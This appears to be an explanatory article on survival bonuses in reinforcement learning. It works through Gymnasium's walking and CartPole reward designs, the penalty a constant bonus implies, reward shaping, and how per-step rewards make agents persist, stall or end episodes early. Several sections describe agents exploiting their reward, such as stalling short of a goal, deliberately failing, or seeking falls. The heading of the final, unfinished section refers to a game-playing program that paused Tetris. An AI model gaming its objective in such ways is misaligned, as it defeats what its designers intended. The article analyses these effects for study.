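# Survival bonuses in episodic reinforcement learning: how ending an episode on failure makes staying alive an objective

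## What a survival bonus is

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward. A survival bonus is a fixed positive reward that the program receives on every time step until it fails. Researchers also call it an alive bonus or a healthy reward. It is common in simulated walking and balancing tasks, where failure usually means a fall, which ends the attempt. The bonus is the same size whatever the program does, so it can influence behaviour only through the number of steps the program survives.

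A standard example is Humanoid, a simulated two-legged body in Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's open-source collection of practice tasks. The goal is to walk forward as fast as possible without falling over. Under the default settings in the *Humanoid* documentation, the body earns 5 points for every step on which its torso stays between 1.0 and 2.0 metres above the ground. The episode ends when the torso leaves that range or after 1,000 steps. From the bonus alone, a humanoid that stays up for all 1,000 steps collects 5,000 points, while one that topples on its 40th step collects 195.

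### The humanoid as a learning problem

The agent is the learning program that controls the body. Every 0.015 seconds of simulated time, it receives the body's state, which here is 348 numbers that record joint angles, velocities, masses and forces. It then outputs an action, a set of 17 torques for the hinges of the abdomen, hips, knees, shoulders and elbows. The simulator advances the simulation by one step and returns the new state and a reward, which is a number that scores the step.

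The agent's policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is usually a neural network, but it can be much simpler. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) got Humanoid to walk with a policy that only multiplies the state by a table of weights. Learning means changing the policy so that it earns more reward.

One attempt, from the starting pose to whatever stops it, is an episode, and its length T is the number of steps, numbered 0 to T−1. The agent's score for the episode is the return, the sum of its rewards with later ones scaled down:

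G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γ^(T−1) r_(T−1)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a 5-point bonus 100 steps ahead (a second and a half for the humanoid) counts as about 1.8 points now. At γ = 1 it counts in full. Chance affects the starting pose and often the movement, so the formal aim is to maximise the average return. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) formulates the problem this way, using states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, a reward function and a discount factor. The solution is the best policy.

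The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onward if it follows its policy. States that give the same reward can have very different values. A humanoid standing on both feet and one tipping past the point of recovery may both earn 5 points on the current step, but the first has a much higher value because it has many more steps to come.

Returns on this task therefore depend heavily on when the body falls. Mania and colleagues trained Humanoid by making small random changes to the policy's weights and keeping the ones that helped. As the policies improved, the returns spread further apart, because a small change to a good policy could make the body fall early and lose most of its score. Without a correction for that spread, the steps their method took in changing the weights would have been a thousand times larger by the 300th round of training than at the start.

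An episode can end by termination or truncation. Termination is caused by something that happens in the task, such as the humanoid's torso dropping below 1.0 metre, and the agent can earn no more reward after it. Truncation occurs when the humanoid is still walking at step 1,000, the time limit set by the designers, and doesn't indicate whether the body was in a good or bad state. The simulator resets the body in both cases, so a carelessly written program can easily treat them as the same.

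### The parts of a walking reward

The bonus is only one part of what a walking agent earns. In Gymnasium's walking tasks the reward for a step has the form

reward = survival bonus + forward reward − effort cost − contact cost

although Hopper and Walker2d have no contact cost. The forward reward is proportional to the speed at which the body moves in the intended direction, and becomes negative if it moves backward. The effort cost grows with the square of the torques, which discourages violent movement. The contact cost does the same for hard impacts.

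With Humanoid's default weights, the forward reward at each step is 1.25 points for each metre per second of speed. The effort penalty is 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques, and since each torque is limited to between -0.4 and 0.4, the penalty is at most about 0.27 points a step. The survival bonus for staying upright is 5 points a step. A humanoid would have to run at 4 metres per second for its forward reward to match the bonus, so it can already get a good score by standing still.

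Humanoid is unusual in this respect. The table compares it with the three other bodies, using values from the Farama Foundation's *Hopper*, *Walker2D* and *Ant* pages. Hopper is a torso on a single leg, Walker2d adds a second leg, and Ant has four legs. All four bodies have a limit of 1,000 steps. The last two columns are calculated from the listed weights.

| Body | Bonus per step | What ends the episode as a failure | Speed at which the forward reward equals the bonus | Largest possible effort cost per step |
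|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1 | Torso at 0.7 m or lower, or tilted by 0.2 radians (about 11°) or more | 1 m/s | 0.003 |
| Walker2d | 1 | Torso outside 0.8–2.0 m, or tilted by more than 1 radian (about 57°) | 1 m/s | 0.006 |
| Ant | 1 | Torso outside 0.2–1.0 m | 1 m/s | 4 |
| Humanoid | 5 | Torso outside 1.0–2.0 m | 4 m/s | 0.27 |

Hopper, Walker2d and Ant also stop if the simulation breaks down and produces infinite or, in Hopper's case, absurdly large values.

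The same 1-point bonus matters much more in some bodies than in others. For Hopper and Walker2d, the effort penalty is negligible, so every upright step without backward movement gains points. An untrained Ant that picks its eight torques at random from the full range loses about 1.3 points a step to effort on average. This is more than the bonus, so at first the typical Ant loses points by staying alive. Hopper's page lists a reward threshold of 3,800 points, the usual mark of a solved task. The bonus can supply at most 1,000 of these, and the hopper has to earn the rest by moving.

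The definition of failure needs as much attention as the size of the bonus. Gymnasium classes a body as "healthy" or "unhealthy", and for Ant and Humanoid this depends almost entirely on torso height. Neither has a condition on tilt. An Ant on its back keeps earning its bonus as long as its torso stays above 0.2 metres, and an Ant that leaps above 1.0 metre ends the episode even if it would have landed safely. A Humanoid that crouches too low counts as having fallen. The bonus therefore rewards staying within a range of heights, which is a convenient and usually decent proxy for balance. Hopper's conditions are much stricter, since a lean of about 11 degrees ends the episode.

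Users can change all of these numbers. They can also turn off termination, so that an episode continues until the time limit even if the body falls. Reda and colleagues count survival bonuses and termination rules, along with control frequency and torque limits, among eight design choices that are part of the task rather than the learning algorithm. They argue that neglect of such choices is partly why reinforcement learning has a reputation for brittle results.

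### When the bonus arrives, and on which bodies

For years, the four Gymnasium tasks mistakenly gave the agent its bonus on every step, even the one on which it fell. Since version 5, the agent receives the bonus only while the body is healthy. If b is the bonus and the body falls on the last of T steps, the undiscounted total bonus is now b(T−1) instead of bT.

Losing one bonus makes little difference to an agent that walks for 900 steps, but for a beginner that falls after 20 it is 5 per cent of the bonus total. The step into the fall also no longer scores as well as a step that keeps the body up. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, the announcement of the new version (MuJoCo is the physics engine behind these tasks), credits the change with faster learning but gives no figure for the gain. Scores from before and after version 5 are hard to compare because the release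 also fixed Humanoid's contact cost, which had been stuck at zero in version 4, and Walker2d's right foot, which had less grip than its left.

The four bodies themselves are old. Their models date from around 2012, and the maintainers concede that they are not realistic next to actual robots. Version 5 therefore lets users load models of real machines into the same tasks, and the survival bonus comes along. The announcement includes settings for three of them:

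- ANYmal B, a four-legged robot, goes into the Ant task with a healthy torso height of 0.48 to 0.68 metres.
- Unitree's Go1, a smaller four-legged robot, goes into the same task with a band of 0.195 to 0.75 metres.
- Robotis's OP3, a small humanoid, goes into the Humanoid task with a band of 0.275 to 0.5 metres.

In each case the maintainers adjust the height band to the robot and leave the bonus at its default. For OP3 they also set the effort and contact penalties to zero while the user is still prototyping, which leaves a reward of 5 points for being upright plus 1.25 points for each metre per second of walking speed. At half a metre per second, the robot would earn eight times as much from staying up as from walking. These settings are starting points for users. They show that people still use the bonus with robots less crude than the bodies it was first written for, but they are not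 evidence that a physical robot walks better after training with it.

### Balancing a pole with and without a bonus

A survival task does not need a bonus, and one of the best-known early experiments in reinforcement learning had none. The agent has to balance a pole that is freely hinged to a cart, and it can only push the cart left or right.

Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, gave their learning system only a failure signal, which came when the pole fell past a critical angle or the cart hit the end of its track. A failure follows a long run of pushes, and the signal does not identify which ones caused it. Their system therefore had two parts. An "associative search element" held the control rule and adjusted it. An "adaptive critic element" learned from failures to rate each moment before them, so that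 a position from which the pole had often fallen was itself rated as bad. The control rule could then improve using these ratings, without waiting for the next failure.

CartPole, Gymnasium's version of the task, rewards survival instead of penalizing failure. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the agent earns +1 on every step by default because the goal is to keep the pole upright for as long as possible. The episode terminates when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and is truncated at 500 steps. Unlike the walking tasks since version 5, CartPole still gives the reward on the step where the agent fails. There is no reward for moving forward and no penalty for effort, so the undiscounted return equals the episode length. The maximum return is 500, and the reward threshold is 475.

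CartPole also has a setting that restores the older scheme, which gives a reward of 0 on every ordinary step and −1 on the step that ends in failure. The best possible return is then 0, which the agent gets by never failing.

Both schemes favour an agent that keeps the pole up for all 500 steps, but their scores differ for attempts that fall short, as every attempt does early in training. Without discounting, an agent under the failure-only scheme scores −1 whether the pole drops on the 10th step or the 400th, so the returns don't show which attempt was better. With the +1 bonus, it scores 10 in the first case and 400 in the second.

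Discounting removes most of that contrast. At γ = 0.99, the failure-only return is about −0.91 for a pole that drops on the 10th step and about −0.02 for one that drops on the 400th, because discounting shrinks later penalties more. The agent's return again increases the longer it keeps the pole up, so the constant bonus acts much like a penalty for falling.

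## Why ending the episode gives a constant reward its effect

In CartPole, a bonus of +1 per step gives a discounting agent the same incentive as a single penalty of the right size for dropping the pole. A few lines of algebra show this and give the size of the equivalent penalty, which is larger than the per-step bonus.

### From a bonus to a lifetime

Suppose the agent receives a bonus b on each of the T steps of an episode. The bonus then adds this much to the return:

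B = b + γb + γ²b + … + γ^(T−1) b

Multiplying the sum by γ moves every term one place along. Subtracting γB from B therefore cancels everything except the first term of B and the last term of γB:

B − γB = b − γ^T b

B = b(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ)

Without discounting, every term equals b and the total is simply bT.

At γ = 1, the average bonus total is b times the average episode length. With γ below 1, the agent still earns more by lasting longer, but each further step adds less. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 per step adds up to 9.6 over 10 steps, 63.4 over 100 and 98.2 over 400, and the total can never exceed 100. The agent reaches half of that maximum after 69 steps, about one second of simulated time for the humanoid.

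These totals count from the first step. An agent that has already survived 400 steps has just as much reason to avoid a fall, because at every step it maximises the return from that step onward. Counted from step 400, another 100 steps are again worth 63.4 points.

Discounting also makes the agent prefer a certain episode length to an uncertain one with the same average. Without discounting, a certain 100 steps is worth the same as a coin toss between 10 and 190 steps, which also averages 100. At γ = 0.99, the certain 100 steps are worth 63.4 points and the coin toss only 47.4, because the 90 steps lost in the short episode are discounted less than the 90 gained in the long one.

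### The same incentive written as a penalty

The formula for B splits into two parts:

B = b/(1 − γ) − γ^T · b/(1 − γ)

The first part is the total bonus of an agent that never fails. It is the same for every policy, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The second part is a penalty of b/(1−γ), discounted by T steps. The episode's rewards occur at steps 0 to T−1, so the penalty comes one step after the last reward, when the agent is in the absorbing state, an imagined state that it enters at termination and never leaves.

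A survival bonus of b is therefore equivalent to a single penalty of b/(1−γ) on entering the absorbing state. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 is equivalent to a penalty of 100, and Humanoid's bonus of 5 is equivalent to a penalty of 500. Replacing Humanoid's bonus with a 500-point penalty for falling would leave the ranking of all policies unchanged.

| Discount factor γ | Penalty equal to a bonus of 1 | Penalty equal to a bonus of 5 | Steps until the agent has about half the maximum bonus total |
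|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 50 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 500 | 69 |
| 0.995 | 200 | 1,000 | 138 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 693 |

The implied penalty for a fall depends heavily on γ, which users often think of as a setting of the learning algorithm. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 without changing the bonus makes the penalty ten times as large. The discounted total of any other steady reward grows in the same proportion, so the balance between the survival bonus and a constant forward reward stays the same. A one-off reward, such as 50 points for reaching a target, doesn't grow, so it loses most of its relative weight.

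The size of the equivalent penalty depends slightly on whether the agent receives the bonus on the step where it fails. If it does, a bonus of 1 per step with a discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a penalty of 99 on that step, or 100 one step later. Gymnasium's walking tasks have withheld the bonus on the failing step since version 5, so in those tasks the same bonus is equivalent to a penalty of exactly 100 on the step of the fall.

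In CartPole with γ = 0.99, the default return for any episode that ends in failure is 100 plus 99 times the return under the failure-only setting. For example, if the pole drops on the 10th step, the failure-only return is −0.9135 and the default return is 100 − 99 × 0.9135 = 9.56. Episodes that reach the 500-step limit fit the formula only approximately, because they stop without a failure.

As γ approaches 1, b/(1−γ) grows without limit, so at γ = 1 no fixed penalty can replace the bonus and CartPole's two settings are no longer equivalent.

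### When the constant drops out

The penalty term γ^T · b/(1−γ) varies between policies only if T does. If every policy produces episodes of the same length, B is the same for all of them and cancels when they are compared. It also cancels if T is random but beyond the agent's control, as when a robot's battery fails at a time unrelated to how it walks.

Gymnasium's option to switch off termination comes close to this case. With termination off, a bonus on every step would give 5,000 undiscounted points both to a humanoid that walked and to one that lay on the floor from step 40. In version 5, the bonus still has some influence because a humanoid on the floor is too low to earn it. The bonus then acts as an ordinary reward for posture and no longer depends on when the episode ends.

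A task that never ends is the clearest case of a harmless constant. *Optimal value function of shifted rewards* is a 2020 blog note of that title that starts from the Bellman equation in Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. The equation sets the value of an action equal to the immediate reward plus γ times the value of the best action in the next state. Now add a constant c to every reward, and suppose that every value rises by some amount k. The left side of the equation rises by k and the right side by c + γk. The two agree when

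k = c/(1 − γ)

Every action in every state gains the same k, so the best action stays the best.

In a task that ends, the proof holds only if the agent keeps receiving the constant at every step in the absorbing state, forever. A program that stops the episode omits those rewards. The note illustrates this with a grid in which the agent receives 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. Subtracting 1 from every reward should also give −1 on each step after the goal. If the episode stops at the goal, the agent avoids those later −1 rewards by reaching it, so the subtraction penalizes taking longer to get there. The designer may well want that, but it changes the objective that the subtraction seemed to preserve.

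In the same grid, adding 1 to every reward does more harm than subtracting 1. Each step before the goal now gives a reward of 1, and reaching the goal gives 2. At γ = 0.99, an agent that reaches the goal on its first step gets a return of 2, while one that never reaches it gets 100, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. If the first agent received the extra 1 forever after reaching the goal, its return would rise to 101, and reaching the goal would again be the better choice.

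A constant reward that doesn't change which policy is best can still change how fast the agent finds it. Müller and Kudenko (2025) analyse this effect for Q-learning in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Q-learning keeps an estimate of the return for each action in each state and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. If all estimates start at zero, a positive constant makes the first action the agent tries look better than the untried ones, so the agent tends to repeat it, while a negative constant makes each tried action look worse, so the agent tries the others.

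A bonus can affect training even where it cancels algebraically, because shifting the rewards has the same effect as shifting the starting estimates. Those estimates mattered a good deal in Müller and Kudenko's small test. On a 25-by-25 grid with extra rewards that already pointed to the goal, agents whose estimates started at 1 or −1 had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Agents that started at 0 converged quickly, though their performance took much longer to settle.

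### Zero after the end, and no credit for the next attempt

The derivation gives the absorbing state a reward of zero. This began as a convention that lets one formula cover tasks with and without an ending, since an episode with the rewards +1, +1, +1 has the same return as the endless sequence +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. But zero is also the baseline against which the agent compares each further step it could survive. If the absorbing state instead gave a reward of d per step, the implied penalty for failing would be (b − d)/(1 − γ). This penalty would be zero at d = b, and the agent would gain by failing if d were larger than b.

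The return also has to stop at the end of the episode. In training, the simulator stands a fallen humanoid back up and the bonuses resume almost at once, but they count toward a new return, so the agent gets no credit for them when it learns from the fall.

If the return continued across restarts, a bonus of b on every step would be worth b/(1−γ) to every policy, however often it fell, so it would not affect which policy was best. Under the version 5 rule, a humanoid would lose one 5-point bonus with each fall, plus some forward reward while it got back up to speed. With the ordinary episodic return at γ = 0.99, a fall loses it 500 points in bonuses.

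Average-reward methods maximise the reward per step over an endless run, and they treat a fall as a jump back to the starting pose. Because a fall then barely lowers that average, researchers add an explicit "reset cost" each time it happens. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (Zhang and Ross, 2021) used a reset cost of 100 with the algorithm ATRPO on simulated bodies in MuJoCo, which happens to equal the penalty implied by a 1-point bonus at γ = 0.99.

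*An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks* (2025) compares the two ways of counting rewards. The researchers trained agents on MuJoCo tasks, counting rewards either across resets or only up to the next reset, and then ran each learned policy for 10,000 steps. In most cases, the agents trained across resets earned more reward per step and also reset more often. The researchers think this is because the penalty for resetting was small compared with the gains from aggressive movement. The result fits the algebra, but the experiment changed how all rewards were counted, so it did not isolate the effect of the bonus.

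How large the reset cost should be is less clear. Zhang and Ross varied it and found that ATRPO's results hardly changed. But *RVI-SAC* (2024) calls the best value "generally non-trivial" to find, and the later average-reward algorithm it describes adjusts the value automatically during training. That algorithm in effect maximises the average reward minus λ times the frequency of resets, where λ is the reset cost. Zhang and Ross's result applies to one algorithm on familiar benchmark bodies, so the size of the reset cost may matter more elsewhere.

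### Potential-based shaping and the missing last payment

Researchers often add rewards to a task only to guide learning, without meaning to change which policy is best. Theory gives conditions under which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged, and a survival bonus does not meet all of them.

Randløv and Alstrøm reported in 1998 that they had rewarded a simulated bicycle rider for driving toward a goal without punishing it for driving away. The rider went round in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius. In the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Klassen (2016) reduces the problem to a short row of states with a goal at one end. The agent loses 1 point for every step, and the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal. One step forward and one step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an undiscounted agent earns more by moving back and forth forever than by collecting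 100 points at the goal. The fix is to subtract 3 points for each step back.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when it moves to a better state and loses that gain if it returns. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies are best. They also proved that no other form of added reward can guarantee this without further knowledge of the task. The result is still the usual reference point for work on added rewards, as Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of methods that change such rewards during training.

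Endings need extra care. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, added up the extra rewards over an episode that runs from state s₀ to a final state s_T. Each potential in between enters the sum twice. The agent gains it on arriving in a state and loses the same discounted amount on leaving, so the two cancel. Only the ends of the chain are left:

new return = old return + γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

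The starting potential Φ(s₀) doesn't affect how policies rank, because the agent can't change it. The term γ^T Φ(s_T) can alter the ranking, since the agent's actions affect both where and when the episode ends.

Grześ gives an example in which an agent chooses between two final states. One has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The altered rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above about 0.1 the agent picks the state whose original reward is 0. He had earlier proposed setting the extra reward on the last move to zero, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the end. His solution is to set the potential of the final state to zero, so that the last move subtracts the potential of the state the agent leaves.

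A survival bonus fits into this scheme as a constant potential. Give every ordinary state the potential −b/(1−γ). A move between two ordinary states then earns

F = −γb/(1 − γ) + b/(1 − γ) = b

This is the survival bonus. For the move into the absorbing state, whose potential must be zero, the same rule gives

F = 0 + b/(1 − γ) = b/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and b = 1, the agent would receive 1 point on each ordinary step and 100 points for falling. The discounted sum of these extra rewards is then 100 for an episode of any length, so they don't change the best policy. The 100 points equal the discounted value of collecting a bonus of 1 forever from the step of the fall, so this is the blog note's remedy for the absorbing state, given as a single reward.

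With a survival bonus, the agent would need b/(1−γ) on its last step to be as well off as if it had stayed up, but it gets only b, or nothing in the newer walking tasks. The shortfall is the implied penalty. Grześ's formula gives the same penalty if the designer wrongly leaves the final state's potential at −b/(1−γ). The term γ^T Φ(s_T) then equals −γ^T · b/(1−γ), which is the penalty term from the start of the derivation.

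Müller and Kudenko point out that earlier work on constant reward shifts overlooked the final move, and that adding the same constant to every reward can therefore change the best policy in tasks that end. They also warn that the correct final reward causes problems during training. The guarantee applies only to the best policy, not to the agent's behavior while it learns, so an agent whose estimates start near zero and that receives 100 points for a fall will seek more falls for a while.

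*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) shows more generally that added rewards of this kind leave the best policy unchanged if the expected value of the leftover terms doesn't depend on the agent's current action. For a constant potential that the designer leaves in place at the end, this means the action must not affect the expected value of γ raised to the number of steps remaining. This is the earlier condition for the bonus to cancel, applied to a single decision.

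Changing the best policy is sometimes acceptable. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues (2023) keep non-zero potentials at the end of an episode on purpose. If the only reward is at a goal, zero potentials at the end give every undiscounted attempt that misses the goal the same return, so the return doesn't show whether the agent came close. Because non-zero potentials at the end can change the best policy, their method uses two learners. One explores with the altered rewards, while the other learns from the same experience with the original rewards and provides the final policy. With a survival bonus, designers normally train a single learner on the altered reward and use its policy.

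## When the agent persists, stalls or ends the episode on purpose

How a per-step reward affects behaviour depends on its sign and on what ends the episode early. The agent gains by delaying the ending if ordinary steps earn points, and by ending the episode sooner if they lose points.

| Reward on an ordinary step | The episode ends in failure, such as a fall | The episode ends in success, such as reaching a goal |
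|---|---|---|
| Positive | The agent persists | The agent stalls |
| Negative | The agent fails early | The agent hurries |

A survival bonus therefore suits a balancing task but works against a task where the agent should reach a goal quickly. In the earlier grid, adding 1 to every reward made it better for the agent to avoid the goal. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows the same reversal when the reward per step changes from −1 to any positive value.

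The table assumes that the ending itself pays nothing. Suppose instead that the agent is one step from a goal that pays R on arrival and ends the episode. It can step in now and get R, or wait one step for the bonus b and then step in, which is worth b + γR. Waiting is better if

b > (1 − γ)R, or equivalently R < b/(1 − γ)

An agent that can enter the goal or wait and collect the survival bonus faces the same choice on the next step, so if waiting gives the higher return once, it always does. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99 and a bonus of b = 1 per step, the goal reward has to be more than 100 for the agent to enter the goal. Without discounting, waiting doesn't reduce the value of the goal reward, so an agent with a time limit puts off the goal until the last possible step, however large the reward is.

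Negative rewards lead to a similar calculation. Say an undiscounted agent loses c points per step, is n steps from a goal worth R, and can fail at once for a penalty of F. It does better to go for the goal only if

cn < R + F

With a step cost of c = 1, a goal reward of R = 100 and no penalty for failing, the agent gives up on any goal more than 100 steps away. The same incentive can also disrupt training on nearer goals. An untrained agent that takes 400 steps to reach the goal by chance scores −300, while one that fails immediately scores about 0, so the agent may learn to fail before it learns the route.

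### A grid with a good exit and a bad one

*Making Complex Decisions*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, has an example with both kinds of ending. An agent moves around a grid four squares wide and three high, with a wall in one inner square. It starts in the bottom left corner. The top right square ends the episode with a reward of +1, and the square just below it ends the episode with a reward of −1.

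The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If it hits a wall or the edge of the grid, it stays where it is. All the other squares give the same reward, with no discounting, and the best policy depends on the size of that reward.

| Reward per step | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | Head for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit |
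| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take the shortest route to the +1 exit and risk slipping into the −1 exit |
| −0.04 | Take a longer and safer route, with a small risk left in two squares |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Avoid both exits |

Other policies are best in the gaps between these ranges. Solving the grid's equations directly also gives slightly different values for two of the chapter's boundaries, about −1.65 instead of −1.6284 and about −0.45 instead of −0.4278.

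If every move works as intended, the agent gets a higher return by deliberately taking the −1 exit when the reward per step, r, is below −2. From the start, the −1 exit is four moves away and the +1 exit is five, so their returns are 4r − 1 and 5r + 1. When r is below −2, saving one step is worth more than the two-point difference between the exits. If moves are unreliable, the agent switches at a somewhat smaller penalty per step.

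When the reward per step is near zero, the agent becomes extremely cautious. In the bottom right corner, directly below the −1 exit, it pushes down against the edge of the grid and waits for a slip to carry it left, which takes ten steps on average. Moving left directly takes only about one step, but carries a one-in-nine chance of slipping up into the −1 exit, which would leave the agent about 1.8 points worse off than getting away. That risk lowers the expected return by about 0.2 points. The nine extra steps of waiting lower it by the same amount when the reward per step is −0.022, which is where the −0.0221 in the table comes from.

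A deadline can push the agent back toward risk. In the chapter's example, an agent in the third square of the bottom row with three steps left has to go straight up, past the −1 exit, to have any chance of reaching the +1 exit. With 100 steps left, it has time for the safe route.

If the reward per step is positive, an undiscounted agent can collect unlimited reward by never leaving. *Lecture 18 Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021) shows the best policy for this case, in which the agent can move in any direction from most squares. Its choice matters only in the three squares next to an exit, where it has to pick a move that cannot slip into the exit. A stalling agent may therefore look aimless, because all actions that keep it in the episode are equally good.

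With discounting, a positive reward per step no longer causes stalling if it is below 1 − γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99, because the +1 exit is then worth more than staying.

These are all calculated optimal policies for this grid, and an agent in training may not learn them.

### Stalling caused by discounting

Discounting can also make an agent stall when ending the episode would give it a higher undiscounted total reward. Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, construct a task with two ordinary states and an end state. Moving from the first state to the second gives a reward of −1. From the second state, the agent can end the episode for another −1 or return to the first state for a reward of γ.

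At γ = 0.99, each round trip loses 0.01 points. If the agent circles forever, its total undiscounted loss grows without limit, while ending the episode loses only 2 points. But the discounted return from the first state is −1 for circling and −1.99 for ending, so circling is the best policy under discounting. The agent keeps postponing the final loss, and discounting shrinks the small loss from each later round trip.

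For a task with fixed rewards, a higher γ can solve this problem. Yin and colleagues stress that the problem occurs however close γ is to 1, but that is true in their example only because they set the reward for going back equal to γ, so it rises whenever γ does. If that reward stays at 0.99 while γ rises to 0.999, circling is worth about −5.5 and ending the episode about −2, so the agent ends the episode.

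Their other remedy is to give the end state a value above zero and tune that value. In the three-state example at γ = 0.99, any value above about 1.01 makes the agent finish. The same change would weaken a survival bonus in a walking task, where the agent stays upright because the end state, a fall, has a low value.

### How a bonus can outweigh progress

The bonus can be too large even when a fall is the only way an episode can end early. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a robot chooses one of three gaits and keeps to it. On each step it earns a forward reward v plus the bonus b, and then falls with probability p.

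| Gait | Forward reward v | Chance of a fall per step p | Average number of steps until a fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | Never falls |
| Walking | 1 | 0.002 | 500 |
| Running | 3 | 0.02 | 50 |

The robot always gets the first step's reward. It gets the second only if it hasn't fallen, which has probability 1 − p, and discounting multiplies that reward by γ. Each later step brings another factor of γ(1 − p), so the value of a gait is

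V = (v + b)(1 + γ(1 − p) + γ²(1 − p)² + …) = (v + b)/(1 − γ(1 − p))

At γ = 0.99, the three gaits have these values:

| Bonus b | Standing | Walking | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 83.5 | 100.7 |
| 1 | 100 | 166.9 | 134.2 |
| 5 | 500 | 500.8 | 268.5 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 918.2 | 436.2 |

Running is best for bonuses below about 0.34, walking is best from there up to about 5.05, and standing is best above that. The designer changes only the bonus, which is the same for every gait, while each gait's forward reward and chance of falling stay fixed.

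The bonus favours safer gaits because they last longer. The discounted number of remaining steps is 100 for a standing robot, 83.5 for a walking one and 33.6 for a running one. Raising the bonus by 1 therefore adds 100 to the discounted return from standing but only 33.6 to the return from running. A large enough bonus outweighs the forward reward that the robot gives up by choosing a safer gait.

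The upper threshold also follows from a single step. Suppose a robot that would otherwise stand still forever takes one walking step. It gains 1 point of forward reward but has a 0.002 chance of falling and losing all its later bonuses, which are worth γb/(1 − γ). That loss is the penalty implied by the bonus. At b = 5.05 this penalty is 500 points, so the expected loss is 1 point, and stepping and standing still are equally good. If the robot gets no bonus on the step where it falls, as in Gymnasium's newer walking tasks, the threshold is exactly 5.

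The best gait also depends strongly on the discount factor:

| Discount factor γ | Running is best | Walking is best | Standing is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | b below 11.6 | b from 11.6 to 55.6 | b above 55.6 |
| 0.99 | b below 0.34 | b from 0.34 to 5.05 | b above 5.05 |
| 0.999 | For no positive b | b below 0.50 | b above 0.50 |

In Gao's lecture notes, a discount factor of 0.9 can stand for a 10 per cent chance that the next step never comes. On this reading, even the standing robot has a 10 per cent chance of being stopped at every step, and walking raises that to only 10.18 per cent. Standing avoids only that small extra risk, so the bonus must be very large to make it worthwhile.

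At γ = 0.99, the standing robot's chance of being stopped is 1 per cent, and walking raises it to about 1.2 per cent. The extra risk is nearly the same size as before but makes up a much larger share of the total, so both thresholds are lower. At γ = 0.999, falls account for most of the chance of being stopped in either moving gait. Walking beats running even without a bonus, and a bonus of 1 point is enough to make standing best.

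Unlike the robot in this example, a real robot can switch between gaits, and its chance of falling usually drops as it learns. Standing still may also be difficult, especially on one leg. The thresholds are specific to these invented numbers, but a large bonus and a long horizon will favour standing still in any task where standing still is safe and moving is risky.

### When staying up costs more than it earns

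A bonus can also be too small, and the result may be worse than a slow gait. Suppose the robot can only stand, standing costs 0.5 points of effort per step, and falling at once costs and earns nothing. The value of standing forever is

V = (b − 0.5)/(1 − γ)

With b = 0.3 and γ = 0.99, the return from standing is −20. Falling at once gives a return of 0, so falling is the best policy until b exceeds 0.5. The discount factor changes how much the robot loses by standing but not this threshold, because the reward has the same sign at every step. The designer could also keep the robot up by leaving the bonus at 0.3 and adding a penalty of more than 20 points for a fall.

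An untrained Ant in Gymnasium loses more reward to the effort penalty on an average step than it gains from the survival bonus, but failing is still not its best policy. It loses reward because it thrashes about, and it could avoid nearly all of the penalty by keeping still. Until it learns to do so, its short episodes tend to score better than its long ones. An Ant that happens to jump too high and end the episode loses less reward than one that thrashes for 1,000 steps, so a learning algorithm could reinforce the jump. The sign of the reward therefore affects the agent's behaviour early in training as well as the best policy.

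### The program that paused Tetris

One well-known case of stalling comes from a program that used neither a survival bonus nor reinforcement learning. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes the program, which plays Nintendo Entertainment System games without being given their rules. Murphy assumed that winning always means increasing some value in the console's memory, such as the score, the level number or the player's position.

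The program takes a recording of a person playing and searches the console's 2,048 bytes of memory for sequences of bytes that tend to increase as the recording goes on, comparing earlier bytes in a sequence before later ones. It gives more weight to sequences that end much higher than they began. It then tries button presses on an emulator, a software copy of the console, and looks for ones that increase these values.

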